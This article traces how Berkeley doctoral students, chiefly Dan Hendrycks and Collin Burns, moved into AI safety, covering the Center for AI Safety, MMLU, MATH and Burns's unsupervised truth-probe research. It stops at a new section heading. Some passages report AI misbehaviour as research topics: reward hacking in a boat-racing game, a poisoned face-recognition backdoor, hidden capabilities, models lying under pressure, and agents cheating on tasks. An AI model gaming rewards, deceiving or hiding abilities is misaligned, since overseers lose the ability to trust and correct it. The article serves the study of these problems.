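# How Berkeley doctoral students in statistics and computer security moved into AI safety work

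## The research groups, the degree and the employers

AI safety is research and institutional work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, misuse or systems pursuing unintended goals. Several people who now run or shape organisations in this field were doctoral students in a few research groups at the University of California, Berkeley. Jacob Steinhardt leads one of these groups, in statistics and computer science, and Dawn Song and David Wagner lead groups in computer security. Former students of these groups include Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in 2022, and Collin Burns, Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones, who have all worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

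These students all entered ordinary doctoral programmes, not degrees in AI safety. The rules of those programmes explain much about how a student ends up with a particular professor, who funds the student, and what the student gives up by leaving for a job.

### How the doctorate works

An American doctorate in computer science or statistics is more like a long, salaried research apprenticeship than a course of lectures. Students can enter with only a bachelor's degree. Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS) has a target of 11 semesters, or five and a half years, for finishing the degree, according to its *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024). The norm in statistics is five years, according to UC Berkeley's 2022–23 programme guide, *Statistics*.

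Students spend much of the first two years on courses. EECS students also take an early oral examination, which professors mark out of ten, with six as the pass. Students usually take the qualifying examination around the third year, when a committee decides whether they can probably produce an acceptable dissertation. UC Berkeley's *About the Program*, the equivalent guide for EECS, says a candidate may be only in the early stages of a research project at that point. In the remaining years, students do research, write a thesis and give a public talk about it.

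The adviser is the professor who supervises a student's doctoral work, judges when the thesis is ready and is the first person the student turns to about funding. A new EECS student without an adviser gets a temporary one, spends two semesters visiting research groups, and has to settle on a permanent adviser by the end of the first year. Professors may decline a student's request, sometimes for lack of funds, and a student who cannot find an adviser has to leave the programme. Statistics students have longer, and look for a thesis adviser in their second and third years.

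UC Berkeley's EECS department promises full financial support to doctoral students who make good progress. After the first year, this usually means a paid research post with the adviser, along with some required teaching. Summer pay also generally depends on the adviser, so the department urges students to arrange it before their first summer. Students who win an outside fellowship, such as one from the National Science Foundation, depend less on their adviser's grants. Students may change advisers later, and quite a few do so after the master's degree that many earn along the way, though the department warns that it can be awkward to leave an adviser who has put time and money into them.

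Most EECS students stay on campus in the summer to continue their research. Others spend a summer or more at an industrial or government laboratory, and these internships are an obvious way for students and future employers to get to know each other. The department tells new students that most advisers will expect a pace of research that rules out an industry job during term.

A student who gets a tempting job offer in the third or fourth year can withdraw with little more than a form, but coming back is harder. The department does not guarantee readmission, and it asks a returning student for a statement of what has changed, a plan for research and funding, and a letter from a professor who will act as adviser and vouch for the financial support. In practice, a student can return as long as some professor wants them back and can fund them. Whether leaving is a sacrifice then depends mostly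 on what the student still hoped to get from the degree, which may not be much in a field where companies hire on the strength of published papers.

### The three advisers

Steinhardt took his doctorate in computer science at Stanford University under Percy Liang. He became a Hertz Foundation fellow in 2012, according to the foundation's page *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Towards the end of his time at Stanford, he announced on his home page there, *Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt@cs)*, that he would join Berkeley's statistics faculty in the fall of 2019. He planned to spend the interval at OpenAI and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He had already co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out practical research problems for the field, with a group including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

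Steinhardt was still an assistant professor of statistics in 2023, when he received an early-career fellowship, which Schmidt Sciences lists under its AI2050 programme (*Jacob Steinhardt*). By April 2025 he was an associate professor in both statistics and EECS and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab he co-founded, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a speaker's biography for a conference in Singapore.

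Steinhardt's old home page is evidence about how much the groups shaped their students and how much they attracted people who had already decided to work on AI safety. On it he wrote that he was interested in the long-term impacts of AI, and he linked to an essay on the safety of AI systems. EECS tells its students to read professors' web pages before they choose an adviser. Anyone who followed that advice in 2019 knew what Steinhardt cared about, and it seems likely that some of his students came to him for that reason.

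Song's route was more conventional. She finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2002, taught at Carnegie Mellon University until 2007 and then returned to Berkeley as faculty, according to Wikipedia's *Dawn Song*. Her research interests have shifted over the years. An older biography, Coursera's *Prof. Dawn Song*, lists security and privacy in computer systems and networks, from software to applied cryptography, but not machine learning. By 2025, when she was elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, her interest was "deep learning and security", according to the Academy's *Dawn X. Song*. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI systems, and a student who joined her group late in that shift would have found rather different projects from one who joined in 2007.

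Wagner also earned his doctorate at Berkeley, under Eric Brewer, and is a professor of computer science in EECS. He became known for his work in cryptography and software security. According to CITRIS's *Professor David Wagner*, he co-designed a finalist in the competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher that the US government adopted for general use, and advised on the security of voting machines. Dark Reading's undated author profile, *David Wagner*, lists security for generative AI first among his current topics.

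All three groups are separate from Berkeley's better-known Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety center built around the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The center's *Our People* page does not list Steinhardt, Song or Wagner among its faculty.

### What statistics and security each brought

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed set of examples, and a statistician's first worry is how it will perform on later data that differ from them. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may do well on images from the hospital that supplied its training data and worse on images from another hospital with different scanners and patients. Such differences arise even though nobody intends them. A statistician would naturally measure the model's average error on the new data and check whether its stated confidence drops when its errors increase. As a graduate student, Steinhardt approached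 this problem by looking for formal "contracts", guarantees about a model's behaviour that would hold across many possible kinds of input, so that a user could rely on them without knowing which data the model had learned from.

Security researchers assume an opponent who looks for failures and changes tactics after every repair. Suppose a spam filter lets through one unwanted message in a thousand. That is a decent average for ordinary mail, but a spammer who finds the one message that gets through can send it a million times, and the filter will fail nearly every time. An average error rate is therefore a poor measure of safety under attack. Researchers in this tradition write down a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can change, and judge the system by the worst outcome possible under that model.

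Testing alone cannot settle that worst case, because the next attacker may try something that no tester thought of. This is why researchers are interested in proofs. Steinhardt wrote on the same Stanford page that his goal was machine-learning systems that are secure against every attack within a threat model, not just the known ones. But a proof covers only the threat model. If it assumes that an attacker can alter each pixel of a picture slightly, it offers no protection against one who rotates the picture.

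Song has applied the security view to present-day AI. *Safe Secure AI* is a third party's notes on talks she gave in 2025, so it is a weak source for her exact words. According to the notes, she argued that attackers have more reason to attack as AI controls more systems, and that they can do more damage as AI becomes more capable. If she is right, a test that leaves out the attacker becomes less informative with each stronger model.

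The terms "robustness" and "evaluation" draw on both traditions. Robustness is how well a model keeps working on unusual inputs, which are a statistical concern, or hostile ones, which are a security concern. An evaluation is any systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do. A statistician reading one will want to know whether the test questions resemble real use, while a security researcher will ask what a determined user could have extracted from the model with another week of trying.

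The professors don't divide neatly by these habits, and the labels "statistics" and "security" are better guides to where a professor began than to what the students did. Steinhardt, the statistician of the three, was writing about attacks on machine learning, including ones that plant corrupt examples in the training data, before he had any students at Berkeley.

### The employers

Four kinds of employer come up repeatedly in these careers. One is the safety nonprofit, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which pays for research and public work with grants and donations and sells no AI products.

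Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Their safety teams study the labs' own models, often before public release. Much of that work is alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's evaluator of AI models. It is part of the Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

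An independent evaluation lab examines models that other organisations have trained and tries to give outsiders a way to check the companies' claims about those models.

Frontier labs do both safety research and capabilities research, which aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, so a job at one does not show that a graduate works on safety. A person's team and published work are better evidence, but even these can leave doubt, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

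### Who counts as a student of these groups

A person counts if Steinhardt, Song or Wagner advised them as a doctoral student, even if they left without the degree. Undergraduates, postdoctoral researchers and co-authors do not count, however closely they worked with the group.

Any such rule excludes some real collaborators. Jessy Lin, for example, wrote a 2025 workshop paper with Steinhardt, Anca Dragan, Dan Klein and others, according to ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob*. But *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of Berkeley theses and their supervisors, names Klein and Dragan as Lin's formal advisers, so the rule leaves Lin out. A looser rule would include much of Berkeley's AI faculty and their students, and readers would learn little about the three groups in particular.

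Most of the students labelled "statistics" or "security" took, or were working towards, degrees in computer science. EECS lets professors from other departments advise its students by special request and lets affiliated professors co-advise them, so a computer science student could work under a statistician without changing programme. Steinhardt is the only adviser on Alexander Pan's thesis, "Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents", which appears in the 2026 list alongside work on power converters and robot learning.

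Students also often belonged to two groups at once. Of the 48 separate theses in that list, 18 have two advisers. Song and Steinhardt both advised Hendrycks, so he is both a "security" student and a "statistics" student. Adding up the groups' alumni without checking for such pairs counts some people twice.

The four well-known students all reached prominent jobs in or near AI safety. They attract attention because of what they went on to do, so we can infer very little from them about how often that happens. The 2026 list contains one thesis from Steinhardt's group, one from Wagner's and none from Song's. Pan's thesis, from Steinhardt's group, is about misaligned AI. Julien Piet's, written under Wagner and Vern Paxson, is about using AI to detect misuse in internet systems, and most people would classify it as computer security from its title alone.

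## Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks is executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which he and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022, the year he finished his Berkeley doctorate. CAIS is separate from CAISI, the government evaluator. Much of what CAIS does grew out of how Hendrycks worked as a student, when he led large teams of other students, several of them at other universities. He was already interested in safety when he came to Berkeley.

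### Before Berkeley

Hendrycks studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Chicago. Scharfenberg's Boston Globe profile, *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe* (2023), dates his commitment to AI safety to those years. Hendrycks told Scharfenberg that the decision was partly influenced by 80,000 Hours, a career programme associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He also said that a religious upbringing had put moral questions at the centre of his life and made him alert to the idea that things could go very wrong for humanity. He denied ever having been an effective altruist, and he thinks AI safety can be separate from the movement.

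His first paper was not about safety at all. In a podcast interview from September 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalled wanting to show that he could do ordinary machine-learning research before he moved on to safety. In the first week of his first internship, in 2016, he came up with a new activation function. This is the simple formula that each unit of a neural network applies to the sum of its incoming signals. The usual choice at the time, called ReLU, passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, which leaves a sharp corner at zero. Hendrycks smoothed the corner with

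GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. A sum of 1 becomes about 0.84 and a sum of −1 becomes about −0.16, while large positive sums pass through almost untouched and large negative ones almost vanish. According to the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks*, a short biography, GELU became the default in nearly all leading models, including GPT-3. It was capabilities research, as Hendrycks himself says, and he says he has worked on safety ever since.

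The dates of his papers fit this account. The first paper listed on the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* page is an October 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel on detecting inputs that a model gets wrong or that differ from its training data. Hendrycks started at Berkeley in 2018 and Steinhardt joined the faculty in 2019, so an existing Steinhardt group cannot have attracted him there. On an old copy of his Berkeley page, Hendrycks names Song and Steinhardt as his advisers and lists two fellowships that supported his research.

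Hendrycks already had his interest in safety and his first research topic before he came to Berkeley, but his projects grew larger there. The 2016 paper had two authors, one from December 2018 had three, and a robustness paper from June 2020 had thirteen, including both his advisers. Author lists in machine learning were getting longer generally, but few doctoral students were first author on teams of that size.

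### How a student team made MMLU

The best-known of these projects is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, now called MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

They wanted a new test because language models kept mastering the existing ones. GLUE, a popular set of tasks, came out in 2018, and the best models outscored people on it within a year. They surpassed people on its harder replacement about as quickly. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been building a test of ethical understanding when he noticed that models were starting to do reasonably well on it. He looked for trickier cases and found them in questions about tort and criminal law, which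 led naturally to using nearly any exam that people take.

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free sources online. They took practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, as well as questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. Hendrycks said, "Basically we copy and pasted lots of data for a month." The project required many hours of careful, rather dull work and someone to decide what was worth collecting, but it did not require a large computer or a company's data.

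The test was also easy to score. The researchers showed a model up to five solved questions from a subject, followed by a new question with four possible answers, and counted the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would score 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions were all within about a percentage point of guessing. The largest version's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, and in some subjects the two differed on average by as much as 24 percentage points.

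A much smaller model, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9% after other researchers trained it specifically on question answering, so size did not fully explain the scores. The human comparisons are less precise. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. No single person is an expert in all 57 subjects, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8% by combining high scores on the underlying exams and guessing where they had no data.

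Seven people wrote the paper. The table gives their universities in 2020 and the latest dated information about them. For Basart, Zou and Mazeika, that information comes mainly from the Center for AI Safety's list of papers.

| Author | In 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | UC Berkeley | Executive director of CAIS (June 2026) |
| Collin Burns | Columbia University | Berkeley doctoral student, then OpenAI, Anthropic and CAISI |
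| Steven Basart | University of Chicago | Co-author of CAIS papers, most recently in April 2026 |
| Andy Zou | UC Berkeley | Co-author of CAIS papers, most recently in October 2025 |
| Mantas Mazeika | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | At CAIS by July 2023; co-author of its papers as late as September 2026 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | Berkeley professor; co-author of a CAIS paper in October 2025 |
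| Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley | Associate professor at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce (April 2025) |

Three of the five authors who were not professors were outside Berkeley. Burns had published with both advisers before he became a doctoral student there. Mazeika and Basart were not members of the Berkeley groups, but they regularly co-wrote papers with Hendrycks from the first years of his doctorate through 2026, so in effect he had a research staff before he had an organisation to employ it. CAIS also seems to count this earlier work as part of its history, since its research page lists papers from six years before it was founded.

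MMLU lasted much longer than the tests it replaced. GPT-4 brought scores into the high 80s, and Hendrycks said in 2024 that he would consider the test saturated at about 90%, after which the score would stop guiding work on the best models. Frontier models have since reached that point. Some of the scores may be inflated because models were trained on answers posted online. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that memorisation should have produced higher scores and erased the gap between easy and hard subjects, yet law remained hard. This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but weaker evidence against a partial leak, which could raise scores in every subject by a few points without changing their order.

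CAIS and the data company Scale AI released a successor, Humanity's Last Exam, in January 2025. Hendrycks had planned to offer $500,000 to $1 million in prizes for questions that stumped both models and experts, and had expected more than a thousand co-authors. By then, students could no longer find hard enough questions by copying from practice exams.

### MATH, and whether benchmarks help the wrong side

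Models did worst on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU, so the team tested mathematics next. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A model has to produce a final answer, such as 2/3, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the correct one, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than in MMLU. Five of the paper's eight authors had worked on MMLU. The other three were Saurav Kadavath, Akul Arora and Eric Tang, and Kadavath had already written with Hendrycks in 2019.

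A benchmark gives developers a target, so a safety researcher who makes a popular one may speed up the development of the systems he is worried about. MATH is a stronger example of this than MMLU, because it includes a training set of 7,500 problems. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that he believed companies trained their models on these problems, and that collecting their own would cost them several million dollars. He sees nothing improper in companies training on them, since that is the purpose of a training set. But it means a student project gave AI companies a valuable free resource for improving a general skill. MMLU offered much less to train on, with only five worked examples per subject and a small set for tuning.

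Hendrycks has several answers to this charge, though he did not give all of them in reply to it. One is that people can't make a model safe if they don't know what it can do. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors pointed out that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic as it grew, without anyone setting out to teach it. On this view, tests of general ability give people warning of what a model can do, and it would be odd for safety researchers to leave such tests to the companies.

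He also believes that computing power and data drive most progress. He told the podcast that he and his colleagues had found a correlation of roughly 95% between the computing power behind openly released models and their benchmark scores. If that is right, benchmarks mostly record progress that would have happened anyway. However, the developers of all those models were watching much the same benchmarks, so the correlation doesn't show how they would have spent their computing power if those benchmarks hadn't existed.

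The Center for AI Safety's formal answer is that it does not pursue research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general. In practice, it looks for measures that don't improve automatically as models grow. For example, a 2025 benchmark called MASK separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether a model will lie under pressure. On the benchmark, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by a team including Basart and Hendrycks, examined more broadly whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety at all.

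This is a reasonable policy for new safety benchmarks, but it does not cover MMLU and MATH, which were tests of general ability from the start. Neither appears in CAIS's list of papers, although most of Hendrycks's other student work does. Their omission means little, because the list includes three newer entries that CAIS labels "capability benchmark", including Humanity's Last Exam. CAIS evidently still thinks measuring capabilities is worth the risk. That seems right for tests whose results governments and outside researchers can use, but harder to defend for large sets of training problems.

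### A plan for the field

By 2021 Hendrycks was writing about what the whole field should do. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) aimed to turn a general concern about machine learning (ML) into research problems that a student could start on. Hendrycks and Steinhardt, both at Berkeley, wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine learning who was then at Google.

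"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" drew on engineering history to argue for starting safety work early. It cited a US defence report which found that about three quarters of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. It also gave the example of the internet, which engineers designed without much thought for security and which decades of patches have not made secure. The paper argued that commercial incentives could not be relied on to keep systems safe, citing Boeing, which cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

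The paper describes four problem areas. The first is robustness to both rare accidents and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car will meet stop signs that are tilted, half hidden, or held upside down by a traffic officer who wants drivers to ignore them. The authors thought that researchers studying attacks had concentrated too much on image changes too small for people to see. Real attackers can often make obvious changes. A malicious program, for example, does not have to look like any particular harmless one to get past a detector.

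Monitoring means noticing hazards in a system that people are already using. Part of this is calibration. When a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time, so that people know when to rely on the model. Another part is searching for hidden functions. Someone who tampers with the training data could teach a face-recognition lock to open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery but otherwise work normally. The paper also called for large research groups to scan new models for dangerous abilities that nobody had noticed.

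They used "alignment" for the problem of giving a system good goals, including hard-to-define human values such as wellbeing. This is somewhat broader than making it do what developers and users intend. The problem is difficult because systems optimise whatever measure people give them. In one boat-racing game, a program got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without ever finishing the race. A better measure helps, but a strong enough optimiser will search for faults in that one too.

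The last area, systemic safety, concerns risks from the setting in which a model is used. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed using machine learning to find and repair insecure software, since even a well-behaved model could do harm if someone stole it or took it over. It also suggested forecasting tools to help officials make decisions in a crisis, but called this idea speculative.

CAIS's early research follows this plan closely. Its researchers published on forecasting world events in 2022, on ethical behaviour in text-based games in 2023, and on attacks against chatbots in 2023 and 2024. The clearest link is WMDP, a benchmark from March 2024 with 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The 2021 paper had called for tests of hazardous capabilities and for ways to remove them from a trained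 model, and the WMDP paper provided both. Alexander Pan, one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, was a joint first author.

Hendrycks and colleagues had also warned in 2021 that a capability that seems to be gone may only be hidden. A low score on WMDP shows that the model no longer answers those questions well, but researchers still have to try to recover the knowledge to check whether it is only hidden.

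### What a nonprofit could add

CAIS could hire people for work that would never become a thesis chapter. It was small at first, with more than a dozen employees according to TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks*. Scharfenberg reported in July 2023 that CAIS had attracted serious money only in the previous few months, and that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a charity with ties to effective altruism that had also given Hendrycks one of his student fellowships. Hendrycks was therefore more distant from the movement in his beliefs than in his funding.

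CAIS helps other researchers most directly by providing computing power. Academic groups often can't afford to run experiments on large models, so CAIS gives them free time on a cluster of 256 A100s, the Nvidia chips that many companies used to train such models, and employs a team to support the users. On its *Compute Cluster* page, CAIS refers applicants to the student paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and its own ML Safety Course for suitable topics, so the paper became a guide to which outside projects were likely to get computing time. CAIS will consider other topics, but applicants have to explain why they matter for safety.

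Some of CAIS's programmes are for people who have not yet entered the field. Besides the course, it offers a textbook with online lectures. It also brought in philosophers as fellows, five of whom appear in Scharfenberg's profile, to do the kind of work on values that, according to the 2021 paper, scientists could not do alone. CAIS's *Work overview* describes SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. These programmes are examples of field-building, a deliberate effort to increase the number and quality of people in a field. A professor can do some of this, but a university group that ran a help desk, a prize fund and a fellowship for philosophers would have little time left for its own research.

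Hendrycks became widely known in May 2023, when CAIS published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made extinction a respectable subject for politicians to raise. But it did not commit the signatories to any action, and Scharfenberg pointed out that their companies continued to build AI.

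CAIS then sought binding rules, and Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for advanced AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Hendrycks blamed opposition from Silicon Valley, according to Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025). Newsom signed a less sweeping AI bill in 2025.

Publishing has also become a larger part of the work. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Archive* lists an issue about every two weeks since June 2026, with Hendrycks as a co-author of each. He is also editor-in-chief of a magazine that CAIS funds, according to AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*.

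### Advising xAI and Scale AI

In 2023, Hendrycks took on a more contentious role as safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The CAIS newsletter he edited had recently warned that a new AI company from Musk would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask about its safety plans, and the exchange led to the job. He told TIME that his graduate research had helped him get it.

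He did not withdraw the warning. He said that competitive pressure was still the largest risk factor, but he expected xAI to become a leading company whether he joined or not, and he preferred to be in a position to advise it. The argument depends on how much he influences the company, which outsiders can't easily judge. Observer reported that after xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic remarks in 2025, the company added more checks and delays before updates. Hendrycks called this a positive development, but he did not claim that the company had acted on his advice.

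Hendrycks disclosed early that he holds no equity in xAI and receives a salary of $1 a year, an arrangement he told TIME was meant to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography, repeats both terms and describes the role as independent. In 2024 he also began advising Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, for $12 a year. His work for the two companies includes assessing whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and measuring political bias. Observer reported in October 2025 that he still held both roles.

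These terms address the most obvious conflict of interest, since Hendrycks gains almost nothing directly if either company does well. But an adviser can have other reasons to be less critical. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, and several of its researchers have co-written major CAIS papers, so CAIS would lose a research partner in a public quarrel. Hendrycks also told an audience in 2025 that Musk took safety much more seriously than other AI executives did, citing Musk's support for SB 1047, a bill Hendrycks had helped write. That support does count in Musk's favour, but readers may still prefer to hear about xAI's safety record from someone who doesn't advise the company.

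### The centre in 2026

The ties to these companies grew closer in June 2026, when CAIS appointed Devin Kim to the new post of president. Kim was an early employee of xAI, where he led work on the tools and research infrastructure behind the Grok models, and had previously been an engineer at Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), he leads the organisation's research mission, strategy and dealings with policymakers. Hendrycks stayed on as executive director.

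In a second announcement that month, the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Phil Lau, a former head of operations at Google, as vice president of operations and Rochelle Nadhiri as head of public engagement. None of these three had come up through Hendrycks's student teams. The research shows more continuity. CheatBench, a September 2026 benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on difficult tasks, lists both Mazeika and Hendrycks as authors. Other recent projects are further from the 2021 plan, such as one that measures whether models behave as if things can go well or badly for them.

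The largest change is the Frontier Security Institute, a new part of CAIS in Washington that the center announced along with Kim's appointment. It aims to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied governments to understand, buy, govern and use frontier AI. Its early work covers the security of advanced models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and the effects of AI on international politics. Its executive director, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Secretary of Commerce, is chief operating officer.

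Hendrycks already had this concern in 2023, when he told TIME that the most dangerous competition would be between militaries rather than companies. He estimated an 80% chance that an international AI arms race would end in a catastrophe killing all or most of humanity. An institute that helps one country's armed forces adopt AI may seem a strange response to that fear.

Hendrycks offered a possible answer in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper with Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The three argued that states could deter one another from reckless AI projects, much as nuclear powers deter attack, while keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening their own economies and armed forces. It is useful for American officials to understand the technology well if such deterrence works, but if it fails, the institute could end up helping one side advance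 faster in the race that Hendrycks wants to prevent.

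## Collin Burns at OpenAI, Anthropic and the US evaluation agency

Collin Burns worked with Hendrycks on the MMLU and MATH benchmarks. His two best-known later papers are instead about getting a capable AI system to use its knowledge when nobody can check its answers. He wrote the first as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and it led to a job at OpenAI, where he was first author of the second. He later moved to Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked him to direct CAISI, the government's evaluator of frontier models, but then reversed the decision.

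### At Berkeley

Big Think reports that Burns took mathematics classes at the University of Pennsylvania as a teenager. On his own page, Burns lists a 2015 world record for solving a Rubik's Cube in 5.25 seconds. Steinhardt already knew Burns's work from MMLU when he and Dan Klein, a computer scientist who works on language, became Burns's advisers at Berkeley.

Secondary websites disagree about whether Burns finished his doctorate, but the dates suggest that he did not. He was still at Columbia University in 2020, so he can hardly have started before that autumn, and he was at OpenAI by December 2023. That leaves a little over three years for a degree that Berkeley's EECS department expects to take five and a half. The department's list of theses for 2026 does not include one by him. Burns's own page mentions no degree, but it mentions no employers either, so this is weak evidence. It is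 safest to call him a former doctoral student.

### Looking for knowledge inside a model

A language model can learn to write falsehoods even when it has the information to avoid them. If developers train it to imitate human writing, it may pick up common misconceptions. If they reward it for answers that people rate highly, it may learn to write things that sound right but that the raters cannot check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) argues that such a model might still represent the truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks. Burns wrote the paper with Haotian Ye of Peking University, who contributed equally, and with Klein and Steinhardt.

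They looked for this knowledge in the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability. They normally choose the weights using labelled examples, such as statements already marked true or false. Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid using labels because people cannot provide them for questions they cannot answer.

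They used logic instead. To ask whether cats are mammals, they gave the model the question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". Exactly one of these versions is true. The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and a program adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

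The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part penalises indecision. Together, they make the loss low only when one probability is near 1 and the other is near 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of only 0.01. One that gives 0.5 to both is consistent but has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives zero to both has a loss of 1.

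The method could still appear to work by detecting only whether the text ended in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from those for each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions. This removed the general difference between the two words and left the differences between individual questions. They never changed the language model itself.

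The loss is also exactly the same for a probe that reverses every answer, so the method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each test both ways and kept the better result. This uses a small amount of outside information, though they also described how one could in principle avoid it.

They tested the method on six models and ten datasets, covering subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. On average, the probe scored 71.2% and ordinary prompting scored 67.2%. For ordinary prompting, the researchers took the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer. These averages exclude T0, whose developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with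 labels scored 83.7%, so the new method missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

The four-point gain was also uneven across models. T5 improved by almost 13 points, while RoBERTa did about two points worse. Without T5, the average gain would have been just under two points. A more consistent benefit was that accuracy varied only about half as much when the researchers reworded the prompts.

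In an experiment closer to the paper's real purpose, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the test question to see whether the model would continue the pattern. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model was 82.1% with normal prompts and 83.8% with misleading ones. This is good evidence that a model can contain more accurate information than its answers reflect, although it comes from a single model and a fairly mild form of deception.

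The main later criticism is that nothing in the loss refers to truth. The method assumes that few other features of a model's activations flip neatly between a statement and its negation. But a model trained on much of the internet may also represent what most people would say, and that feature would also give a confident yes to one and a confident no to the other. A probe that found it would have a low loss and would repeat popular misconceptions. On easy questions, such as whether cats are mammals, popular opinion and truth agree, so a high score cannot show which the probe has found.

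*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) is one of several critical papers, and it cites another, "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models". The problem is most serious for the use Burns had in mind, because if a system knew things that no person knew, nobody would have the answers needed to check what the probe was measuring.

### The offer from OpenAI

The paper impressed Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *A new AI lie detector can reveal its “inner thoughts”*, a repost of part of the Big Think article, Leike offered Burns a job in response. Burns declined at first but changed his mind after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally appealed to him.

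The chief executive recruited Burns, then a graduate student, himself. Leike said this was because Burns's method could work where people do not know what is true, and so might apply to systems smarter than humans. That seems a more likely reason than the method's four-point gain over prompting. Burns had made some progress on a problem that Leike expected to become urgent, using models that anyone could download.

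In July 2023 OpenAI announced its superalignment team to work on that problem. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. According to TIME's 2023 profile of Leike, they gave themselves four years to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent, and had 20% of OpenAI's computing power for the work. Burns worked in a part of the team that studied generalisation, which is how a model applies what it has learned to new cases.

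### A weak model teaches a stronger one

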